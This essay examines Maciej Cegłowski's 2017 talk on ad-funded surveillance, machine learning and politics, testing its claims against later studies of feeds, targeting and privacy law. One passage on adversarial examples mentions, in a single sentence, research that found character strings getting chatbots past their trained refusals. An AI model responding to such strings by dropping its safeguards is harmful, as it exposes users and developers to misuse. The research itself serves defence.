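# Maciej Cegłowski's "Build a Better Monster": machine learning, surveillance and political manipulation

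## The talk and the advertising economy it describes

"Build a Better Monster: Morality, Machine Learning, and Mass Surveillance" is a talk about how the advertising-funded internet affects politics. Maciej Cegłowski, a Polish-American programmer and essayist, gave it on 18 April 2017 at Emerging Technologies for the Enterprise, a conference for software developers in Philadelphia. He published the text on his personal website, Idle Words, as *Build a Better Monster* (2017).

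Cegłowski came to the United States from Poland when he was six. He worked as an engineer at Yahoo and in 2009 founded Pinboard, a bookmarking site that charges its users and carries no advertising. The biography published with the recording of his talk *Build a Better Monster* (2017) lists him as Pinboard's sole employee. Pinboard showed that a small site can do without ads, but because Cegłowski made his living from it, he also stood to gain from comparing paid sites with ad-funded ones. By the time of the talk, he had also spent some months organizing technology workers.

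Donald Trump had won the US presidency five months before the talk, and Cegłowski described an industry that suspected it had knocked down "the load-bearing walls of our democracy". He scorned the remedies then popular with executives, such as better fact-checking and more empathy, because they left out the possibility that the industry's own products had contributed. The text gets two dates wrong, referring to a "2017 election" and placing Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in 2012 instead of 2013. At the end Cegłowski thanks Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who writes on technology and politics, for "many of the ideas in this talk", though he names her only once in the body, for the claim that learning algorithms are alien.

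"Build a Better Monster" argues that advertising pays for the web and rewards companies for recording what people do. Those records also train machine-learning systems, which become very good at provoking clicks and shares in ways their makers do not fully understand. Campaigns and propagandists can use the same systems, whose feed ranking and microtargeting make politics more extreme and less visible to the public. Cegłowski argues that programmers can still change this, but not for long. In his 2017 abstract for the talk, he called the arrangement a "massive, uncontrolled social experiment" and complained that the industry was running it "in production", a programmers' term that here means on live users.

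### Surveillance as a business model

Surveillance capitalism is a business model that earns money by recording what people do and using the record to predict or influence them. Cegłowski used the phrase as a heading but didn't define it or say where he got it. Its best-known theorist is Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School. In *Big Other*, Zuboff (2015) described it as a new "logic of accumulation" and compared Google's place in it to that of General Motors in the managerial capitalism of the twentieth century. She based her argument on two articles by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who had written that a computer in the middle of every transaction lets a company extract data, monitor contracts, personalize services and experiment continuously. On the paper's opening page, she wrote that surveillance capitalism aims to "predict and modify human behavior as a means to produce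 revenue".

Zuboff makes much broader claims in her later dictionary-style entry, printed in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). She writes that surveillance capitalism "claims human experience as free raw material" and threatens human nature as industrial capitalism threatened the natural world. Cegłowski describes the founders of these companies as likable people who would rather build robots and Mars rockets, and writes that "Surveillance just pays the bills." His account doesn't depend on claims as broad as Zuboff's, so a reader can accept it and still doubt that capitalism has mutated into something new.

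Governments conduct surveillance to police or govern people, while advertising companies do it to sell to them. Cegłowski found it striking that private industry had done nearly all the work of surveillance, and that the alarm over Snowden's disclosures never spread to commercial tracking, which he thought far more intrusive. He said that outside China, a few American companies kept the records permanently and under almost no legal control.

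### How a tracked ad reaches the page

Cegłowski spoke only of real-time auctions and "a maze of intermediaries", but the process usually follows the same steps. When a reader opens a page with an empty ad slot, the page sends the available information about the reader to a supply-side platform, which sells space for the publisher. The platform forwards this to an advertising exchange as a bid request. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *What is Real Time Bidding*, the request can contain device identifiers, an IP address, a GPS location and browsing history. The exchange broadcasts it to several demand-side platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers. Each checks the request against profiles built up over time, decides what the reader is worth and makes an offer. The winner's ad loads, and the whole process takes milliseconds.

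This is the core of third-party advertising, in which an outside network places the ad and can follow the reader from site to site. The identifier lets a bidder recognize a visitor to a recipe site as the person who was reading about mortgages an hour before.

Every bidder in the auction sees the reader's data, though only one wins. The digital-rights group EFF points out that bidders can store the data even if they buy nothing. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), buyers have pushed publishers to share as much as possible about their readers, because more detailed information about a reader brings a higher price. The FTC says that potentially dozens of bidders take part in an auction, while EFF says thousands.

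In its case against the data broker Mobilewalla, the FTC alleged that the company kept location data from ad auctions it had lost, against the exchanges' rules. According to EFF, Mobilewalla held data on more than a billion people, an estimated 60 percent of it directly from auctions, and sold it for purposes that included tracking union organizers and people at Black Lives Matter protests. Another broker, Near Intelligence, used auctions to collect data on more than a billion devices and sold it to the US Defense Department. Commercial and government surveillance are thus separate when data is collected but much less separate once brokers sell it. This is a stronger version of the worry Cegłowski raised in his talk.

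Much online advertising never passes through an open exchange. Google sells the ads beside its search results itself, and Facebook sells the ads in its feed, so the personal data can stay inside each company. Cegłowski discussed both kinds of business without distinguishing open auctions, which leak personal data to outsiders, from closed ones, which concentrate it.

### Data hunger

Cegłowski gave two motives for what he called the companies' data hunger: to target advertising and to train machine-learning algorithms.

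Cegłowski thought that ad targeting worked poorly and that its poor results encouraged more tracking. Many advertisers could not use the tools on offer, and fraudsters had learned to game the auctions with automated clicks, so much of the trade was "robots serving ads to robots". Fraud makes the networks track more closely, since they have to tell people from bots. Disappointing ads also leave room for what he called investor storytime, the practice of selling investors on what future ads will earn instead of what present ads earn. Each new format keeps that story believable for a while because it draws more engagement until people learn to ignore it. These changes in format hurt publishers. His example was Facebook's Instant Articles, a fast-loading format that news sites adopted shortly before Facebook turned its attention to video.

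As evidence that targeting works badly, Cegłowski said that the bank JPMorgan Chase had stopped advertising on 95 percent of the websites it had been using and seen no measurable difference in "engagement". The New York Times had reported a larger cut in March 2017. Its figures, as repeated in Digiday's *After cutting back site list in March*, show Chase going from 400,000 sites a month to 5,000, a reduction of 98.75 percent. The bank's chief marketing officer, Kristin Lemkau, told the newspaper of "little change in the cost of impressions or the visibility" of the ads, as quoted by Marketing Dive. These are measures of price and display, not engagement, and she reported them within days of starting the cut.

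Chase also had little to lose by cutting sites, since only 12,000 of the 400,000 had been producing any clicks on its ads, according to Business Insider. Within about six months the bank had gone back up to 10,000 sites. An advertising executive told Digiday that the most popular sites carry far more traffic than the many less popular ones, so cutting the number of sites reduces the number of readers by a much smaller proportion. The episode is good evidence of waste, but it provides almost no evidence about whether tracking improves an ad's results, because Chase changed the list of sites where its ads ran.

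Evidence from the time gives less support to the investor storytime argument. In *How Google and Facebook Have Taken Over the Digital Ad Industry*, Ingram (2017) reported that January that funding for advertising-technology companies had fallen by a third in a year, from $3.2 billion to $2.2 billion. Investors had apparently lost confidence in the smaller companies' promises. Emarketer's *Meta to Surpass Google in Digital Ad Revenues for First Time Ever* (2026) credits the later rise of Meta, Facebook's parent company, to automated tools that give advertisers better results for their money, though this is an analyst's interpretation rather than the result of a controlled test. Still, a company whose ads work also has every reason to collect more data, so the growth of tracking cannot by itself confirm that failure drives it. Later evidence gives more support to the argument about fraud. IAB's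 *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), from the industry's American trade body, reports that bots account for over half of global web traffic and complicate the measurement of ads.

The second motive for collecting data is to train machine learning systems. Cegłowski described machine learning as fairly simple mathematics applied to enormous data sets, so a company that wants a better recommendation engine or translator wants more examples of human behavior. Some of the resulting systems are good enough to sell as products, such as Google Home and Amazon Echo, which he called "always-on home microphones", and the Nest thermostat, which has a motion detector. Machine learning makes these devices possible, and they produce new data once they are in people's homes. The cycle continues only if the company keeps that data and uses it to train its systems or sell ads. Cegłowski assumed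 that companies do this and offered no evidence about any particular device, though the incentive he described is clear.

### The size of the market

Cegłowski put the online advertising market at $60 billion in 2015, with half going to Google, $8 billion to Facebook, and about 65 percent to the two together, though $38 billion is 63 percent of $60 billion. His figures all appear in Ingram's article, which took them from Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research who had said "close to 65%". They cover only the United States, where revenue was $59.6 billion according to MediaPost's *IAB Reports $59.6 Billion In 2015, Mobile And Programmatic Drive Growth*.

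Pew Research Center's *Digital News Revenue* (2016) also gives 65 percent for that year, $38.5 billion out of $59.6 billion, but as the combined share of five companies: Google, Facebook, Yahoo, Microsoft and Twitter. The two versions cannot both be right. Eight days after the talk, Ingram (2017), in *Google and Facebook Account For Nearly All Growth in Digital Ads*, cited estimates that gave Google and Facebook more than three-quarters of the American market, while the trade body complained of "misreporting". Cegłowski's 65 percent falls within a wide range of estimates, which differ partly because some analysts count Google's sales before it pays the sites that carry its ads and others count them after.

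The market has since grown almost fivefold. The IAB reports that American internet advertising revenue reached $294.6 billion in 2025 and that the ten largest companies took 84.1 percent of it. In the last quarter of 2015, the top ten had 75 percent, according to MediaPost. Emarketer estimates Google's worldwide advertising revenue for 2025 at $214.06 billion and Meta's at $196.17 billion. In April 2026, it forecast that Meta would overtake Google by the end of the year.

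The talk describes an advertising market of two companies, but Amazon is now a third major seller, with $68.64 billion in advertising revenue. Emarketer's *The Triopoly's market share dip exposes new digital trends* finds that the three companies' combined share of American digital advertising has fallen from a high of 73.9 percent. It also finds that their share of all American advertising, online and off, rose from 47 percent in 2020 to 59 percent in 2025.

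### Alien failure modes

Cegłowski thought it a dangerous fallacy to assume that systems that match people at tasks such as recognizing objects will also make mistakes as people do. Following Tufekci, he called the algorithm "irreducibly alien, a creature of linear algebra", and he used the term "alien failure modes" for errors that are hard to foresee because they do not resemble human ones. In his main example, a classifier labels a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after someone adds the right kind of noise, even though the picture looks unchanged to a person.

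The ostrich example comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They found such changes for every image they tried. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, to label a varied set of photographs "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

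Random noise is much less effective at fooling a network. When the researchers added so much of it to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still got about half of them right, but it got none of the specially altered digits right. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained system.

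Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the fact that much of what a network does is close to adding up pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. If every pixel is changed slightly in whichever direction raises the score for "ostrich", the effects add up. With many thousands of pixels, the total effect is large even though no single change is visible. This supports the "linear algebra" half of Cegłowski's phrase.

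Cegłowski overstated his case when he said that such mistakes "have no relationship to how human vision works". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, cites evidence that the same images also fool people who see them only briefly. Szegedy and colleagues described the errors as low-probability pockets that random sampling rarely hits, so they don't ordinarily turn up unless someone looks for them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes how people have produced them in the physical world with patterned glasses and stickers disguised as graffiti.

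AlexNet dates from 2012, so the altered photographs it labeled as ostriches don't show how often a current model misreads a photograph. Still, the method of attack kept working on later networks. Training on altered images made models harder to fool but did not make them safe. In 2023, researchers ran a similar search over text and found strings of characters that got chatbots to answer requests their developers had trained them to refuse.

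Cegłowski's main concern was the effect on people, which he approached by analogy with classifiers. He reasoned that if a classifier can be excellent on average and still make absurd mistakes in cases nobody thought to check, a system that learns which posts will provoke a reaction may also go wrong in ways its engineers would not notice, with no "moral compass" to stop it. The analogy is imperfect, because an adversary had to search for the ostrich error, while a feed can learn to serve outrage without one, and people can recognize that failure once they see it.

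## Whether ranking and targeting manipulate politics

Cegłowski's case against the advertising economy rests on four claims about politics. He argued that ranking feeds for engagement favors provocative political posts, though nobody programmed it to, and then moves users toward the political fringes. He also argued that campaigns can use microtargeting, which he said worked "to great effect" in the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election, and that political messages escape public scrutiny because each person sees a different feed. Later research supports the claims about provocative posts and lack of scrutiny well, but gives much less support to the claims about the political fringes and microtargeting's effect on votes.

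### The five-click trial

The night before the talk, Cegłowski opened YouTube in a private browser window, so the site had no viewing history for him. He started from a news item about demonstrators clashing in Berkeley and clicked on recommended links. Within five clicks he had reached a conspiracy site claiming that Trump was planning a world war with North Korea and another about a supposed plan for genocide by FEMA, the US disaster-relief agency. He wrote that starting from a cute animal story leads only to more cute animals. He concluded that the algorithms had learned that people interested in politics respond more when provoked, and told his audience they could prove it by trying the same thing.

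The trial shows that an ordinary news item could lead to such material in a few steps, but not how often viewers get there. YouTube offers many links beside each video, and Cegłowski, who expected the recommendations to lead toward fringe material, chose which ones to follow. He reported one path and did not count the others. He also used a private window, which removes the subscriptions and viewing history that shape a real viewer's recommendations, and he did not measure anyone's opinions before or after. The comparison with animal videos adds a little evidence, though there may be few extreme animal videos to recommend.

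Zeynep Tufekci had done similar trials during the 2016 campaign. According to Ingram's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018), she found the recommendations more extreme than the videos she started with, whatever their politics. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving more sugary and fatty food. Tufekci helped Cegłowski prepare his talk, so her trials are not fully independent support for his. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who worked on the recommendation system, reached a similar conclusion from his own research.

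### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues report a much better test of the claim about provocation. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the site's ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

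The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely the tweets vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. Expressed anger was higher by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and by 0.75 among political ones. Twitter's ranking at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet. If angry tweets draw more engagement, the ranking will favor them without anyone programming it to, as Cegłowski thought.

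Participants wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. That weakens the defense that ranking only gives people what they want. But when the researchers reordered the tweets by what people said they wanted, hostility fell mainly because users saw fewer attacks on their own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

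Some evidence also goes against the idea that hostility itself attracts clicks. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found that political posts on X (formerly Twitter) drew more engagement than other posts, but that political posts expressing partisan hatred or antidemocratic attitudes drew no more than moderate ones. Moving the hostile posts down the feed had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on the site. A company might therefore be able to make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement, which Cegłowski's account gives no reason to expect.

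### Whether the feed changes minds

Seeing angrier posts does not necessarily change a person's opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how recommendations affect opinions in a setting close to Cegłowski's trial. They built an imitation of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, some participants got slanted recommendations, with three of every four on the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got two from each side. Participants could watch up to five videos and spent 23 minutes on average. A fourth experiment gave participants no choice and played fixed sequences, some of which grew steadily more extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants.

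The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations, and conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives with balanced ones. Their opinions barely moved. The exceptions in the first three experiments were two small conservative shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the same experiment. The researchers also found that YouTube's actual recommendations tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones. They could not rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people.

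Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment on a real platform and did find a change in opinions. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. The effects appeared among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

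This is the best evidence that a working feed can influence political views, but the effect differs from the one Cegłowski described. The ranking moved people to the right but had no detectable effect on partisanship or on affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters. The researchers found that X's ranking promoted conservative posts and activists and showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organizations. A feed with a different owner or mix of users might push people in another direction or have no effect.

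People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. That could also explain why, in an earlier experiment, researchers found no effect on political attitudes when they replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 election. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, switching off the algorithm is a poor way to measure the effects it has already had. The two groups on X may also have differed to begin with, since the chronological users had opted out of the default.

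During the 2024 campaign, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users install an extension that used a language model to identify hostile political posts. After three days of ordinary use, it moved those posts up or down their feeds for a week. People who saw fewer of them felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. They took the final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by then.

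The main rival explanation is that extreme creators and their audiences seek each other out. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020. Only 6.1 percent of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent of participants accounted for four-fifths of the time spent on such videos. About 85 percent of the views came from people who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Viewers also tended to arrive through links on other sites, and those who watched most had scored high on hostility to women in a survey two years earlier. Among people who subscribed to neither extremist channels nor the milder ones the researchers called "alternative", only 3 percent watched a video from either kind on YouTube's recommendation.

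Other research suggests the same. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, Brown (2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote a study published that year, as saying that a person who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than usual. But the results conflict. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found a filter bubble, strongest for right-leaning users, and another that found a preference for mainstream channels.

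This evidence cannot establish what YouTube was doing when Cegłowski tried it. In 2019 the company changed its system to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, and it later reported that watch time from such recommendations had halved. Chen and colleagues add that the people most open to extremist videos may have found them before the change. The claim about the fringes may have been true of YouTube in 2017, but Cegłowski made it about any system that maximizes engagement, and the later experiments do not support that broader claim.

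### Microtargeting and the votes of 2016

Cegłowski gave no evidence that microtargeting had been very effective. Most people who believe it was are thinking of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Trump's campaign and had obtained data from the Facebook profiles of up to 87 million people. The scandal broke in March 2018, eleven months after the talk. The company had advertised that it could predict voters' personalities and send them messages to match.

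The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, whose office enforces British data-protection law, seized the company's servers and reported her conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. She found that the company mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that it had probably exaggerated how much data it held. Some of its staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions. She also found that it had taken no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early inquiries involving data from the UK Independence Party, though other firms did target voters for the Leave campaign. Her findings undermine the company's sales pitch, but she investigated how these organizations handled data and did not measure how many votes anyone changed.

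Hunt Allcott and colleagues came closer to measuring that in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025). For six weeks before the vote, they removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users, in a study of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or how people felt about the candidates. Most of the presidential ads went to the parties' own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money. The experiment covered only two platforms in 2020, so it cannot exclude an effect in 2016, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that targeted ads powerfully change votes.

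Targeting can make political ads more persuasive under controlled conditions. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to decide which policy ads to show to which people, and on average this beat other ways of choosing ads by 70 percent or more. The advantage was mainly on one of the two issues they tested, and targeting by more than one personal characteristic added nothing. A campaign that knows a voter's party may therefore gain little from also knowing the voter's browsing history.

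Experiments with chatbots provide stronger evidence for the same point. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Giving a model personal information about the person it was talking to raised its persuasiveness by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions did so by as much as 27 percent, largely because the models then made more factual claims, though more of those claims were also false.

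In a *Nature* paper published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbot conversations about real elections. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect measured for video ads in recent presidential campaigns. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using any.

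In these experiments, most of the persuasive effect came from the message and very little from personal data. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for several minutes, which a campaign cannot count on voters to do. Still, political persuasion by machine now looks possible, apparently without the surveillance Cegłowski thought it required.

### Messages nobody else sees

Cegłowski observed that much political messaging used to be public but now has "an audience of one". Campaigns had always sent some messages privately, for instance by post, but a journalist or opponent could get hold of a leaflet and object to it. When every feed is different, outsiders can't easily tell who received what.

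The Russian ads of the 2016 campaign support his point. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, bought about 3,000 Facebook ads through fake accounts. The public learned of them only in September 2017, ten months after the election, when Facebook announced that it had found them in a search of its own records. Members of Congress published the ads the following May. Platforms have since opened public archives of political ads, but these do not cover ordinary posts that a ranking system promotes to one person and not to another. The researchers who studied Twitter, X and YouTube had to ask volunteers to install browser extensions to see those posts.

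The premise about secrecy matters even if microtargeting is weak, because secrecy prevents opponents from answering a message and makes it harder for anyone to find out whether it worked. Secrecy does not make a message effective, though, and the Russian ads may have persuaded hardly anyone.

### If the ads don't work

Cegłowski pointed out that Facebook and Google would invite regulation if they admitted that their tools worked in politics, but if they denied it, they would be telling advertisers that their money was being wasted. He had a similar problem, because he argued both that commercial ads are badly targeted, citing the Chase episode, and that "the persuasion works" and works the same way in politics as in commerce.

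The best way to reconcile the two claims is to separate ads from feeds. An advertising network has to predict which stranger will buy a car, often with poor data and in a market full of fraud. A feed only has to predict which post will provoke a reaction, and each prediction is tested within seconds, billions of times a day. A company can therefore be bad at targeting ads and very good at ranking posts. Poorly targeted ads can also pay for propaganda, because sites earn money from clicks whether or not anyone buys the product. Cegłowski noted that many fake-news sites in 2016 existed purely for profit and had tried stories on both sides before finding that the right was more profitable.

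This defends the claim about provocation, which the Twitter study supports, but not the claim about votes, because microtargeted political ads go through the same kind of system as the commercial ads Cegłowski thought ineffective. He treated "getting a rise out of people" as a form of persuasion, but someone who shares an angry post usually agreed with it already.

An effect too small for an experiment to detect might still have mattered in 2016, when about 78,000 votes in three states decided the presidency. But the same could be said of every other influence on a close election, and this is a much weaker claim than "great effect".

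### A toolkit for authoritarians

Cegłowski's wider fear was that the advertising economy had produced a "toolkit for authoritarians", which could harm politics without changing anyone's vote. People who know their words are permanently recorded may keep quiet. Leaks can punish those who speak, and he thought the publication of campaign staffers' private messages in 2016 served as a warning to stay out of politics. Friends add to the pressure, and groups united against an enemy will rewrite the past without a censor. Social media rewards conflict but offers no comparable reward for compromise, so people who might have built a movement spend their time on "purity tests".

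The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. The best-known leaks of 2016 came from Russian military hackers who broke into Democratic email accounts. That has little to do with advertising, though it shows the danger of keeping old messages. Engagement ranking favors hostility toward the other side, but the studies of feeds did not look at how activists treat their allies. Cegłowski himself mentions that organizers used Facebook for the 2017 Women's March, which drew more than three million people. His argument is about the period after the march, when a movement needs patience and compromise, and that is much harder to measure.

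Governments' use of commercial data is much easier to document. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have continued to buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. In September 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Secret Service had broken the department's privacy rules in their use of location data gathered from phone apps. One employee had used the data to track coworkers. Data collected for advertising can therefore give the state powers that would otherwise require a judge's approval. The inspector general did not report that the agencies had used the data against political opponents, which would be the purpose of an authoritarian toolkit.

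A person still has to search and interpret such records, unless AI does it. In 2026, using AI for this work became part of a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, whose contract terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's account, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

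Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), where he emphasized that Claude was already widely used for intelligence analysis. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He also argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, because agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal. The two sides were partly arguing about what "lawful" covers, since buying the data is legal.

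In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that a model with too many restrictions might fail during a military operation. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for regulation.

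The dispute supports Cegłowski's view that control over these systems is a form of political power, since a private company's terms of use were blocking something the government wanted to be free to do. It is weaker evidence for his argument about the toolkit itself, because the public record does not show that the department planned to use Claude to monitor Americans, and much of the court's reasoning concerned military reliability. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

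## The proposed remedies and what became of them

Cegłowski proposed short-term remedies, which would reduce the harm while companies went on selling ads as before, and structural ones, which would cut into their income. He compared the short-term measures to disconnecting a bomb's timer and the structural ones to removing its explosives. Companies have since adopted many of the security measures he asked for, and European law now covers part of the structural list, but the tracked advertising that pays for the system is still legal almost everywhere.

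### Software that forgets

Organizers planned the Women's March on Facebook, so the company had a list of everyone who said they were coming. Cegłowski warned on Idle Words that the list would stay on Facebook's servers until the company went bankrupt, got hacked or sold itself to a hedge fund, or until an employee decided to publish it.

Cegłowski proposed letting users choose a date after which a group's messages and membership list disappear. If the organizers had set the event page to expire after a month, anyone who hacked Facebook or served it with a court order in 2018 would have found no list. He argued that Facebook would lose little money because its ad targeting relies mostly on recent behavior. But the expiry date would not protect anyone during the first month, and Facebook might already have used the replies to work out who was politically active. Deleting the list would not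 remove those inferences unless a separate rule, one of his structural proposals, limited how long the company could keep them.

WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, added disappearing messages in 2020, but the feature deletes conversations, not membership lists. Google did more about the location history that Cegłowski complained about. In December 2023 it announced that it would store this history on users' phones and, for people who newly turned the feature on, delete it after three months by default. Once the data had moved, Google could no longer give police a list of every phone near a crime scene.

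### Encryption and security keys

Cegłowski wanted better security because people speak freely only when they know who can read their words. He asked for every private messaging service to use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. He also wanted security keys to become the normal way to log in. A security key is a small device that checks a website's address before it responds, so a thief who sets up a fake login page gets nothing usable. Russian hackers used such a page in 2016 to get into the email of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman.

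Much of this has happened. Six months after the talk, Google launched a program of stricter protection for people at high risk of attack. Apple, Google and Microsoft now support passkeys, which bring the same kind of protection to ordinary phones and laptops. Facebook Messenger began encrypting personal chats end to end by default in December 2023. WhatsApp started showing ads in 2025 while keeping its encryption, which supports Cegłowski's claim that companies could afford the change. Governments can also prevent such changes, although Cegłowski thought managers only had to care enough to make them. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after the UK government demanded access.

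### Cutting off money for extremism

Cegłowski also wanted to stop ads from paying for extremist sites. Google's dominance made this easier, because one company could cut off many sites at once. He proposed using "the tools of surveillance and machine learning in our defense", by monitoring which ads appeared on those sites and contacting the brands. The monitoring would cover ads rather than readers, so it would be much less intrusive than the tracking he objected to. But he didn't say who would decide which sites are extremist.

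In the United States, a coordinated campaign to withhold advertising now carries legal risk, though a single company can still choose where to advertise. An advertisers' group that set standards for avoiding harmful content closed in August 2024, days after X sued it. In 2025 the FTC let two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on condition that they not join agreements to withhold ads from outlets because of the outlets' politics. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, challenged the agency. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company had suffered from an FTC investigation and the merger settlement.

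### The Six Fixes

Before the talk, Cegłowski had been promoting six legal changes. He wanted the law to regulate stored data, because companies would always invent new ways to collect it.

The first remedy would let people examine, download and delete whatever a company holds about them. The European Union had already adopted such a law in 2016, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It lets people see their data, take it elsewhere and, with exceptions, have it erased. California passed a similar law in 2018, and more than a dozen other states have followed. Californians can also use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026.

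A second fix would limit companies to keeping behavioral data for weeks rather than years. The GDPR sets no fixed limit. It lets companies keep personal data for as long as its purpose requires, and the companies state the purpose. In October 2024, in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, the EU's highest court ruled that a social network may not use personal data for targeted ads indefinitely, but it did not set a specific time limit.

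Cegłowski also wanted to ban companies from selling or transferring behavioral data, even in an acquisition or bankruptcy. Californians can opt out of sales, and Maryland has prohibited the sale of sensitive data, including precise location, since October 2025. But California's law does not count a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale.

The most radical proposal was to ban third-party advertising in its present form. Ad networks could choose ads only by the content of the page, and after each request they would have to discard what they had learned. That would end the profiles that bidders consult in an ad auction. The EU's Digital Services Act goes only part of the way. It stops platforms from using profiles to target ads at children, or from targeting anyone by sensitive traits such as religion or health. In 2020 Google promised that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party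 cookies, which let networks follow readers between sites, but it later abandoned the plan.

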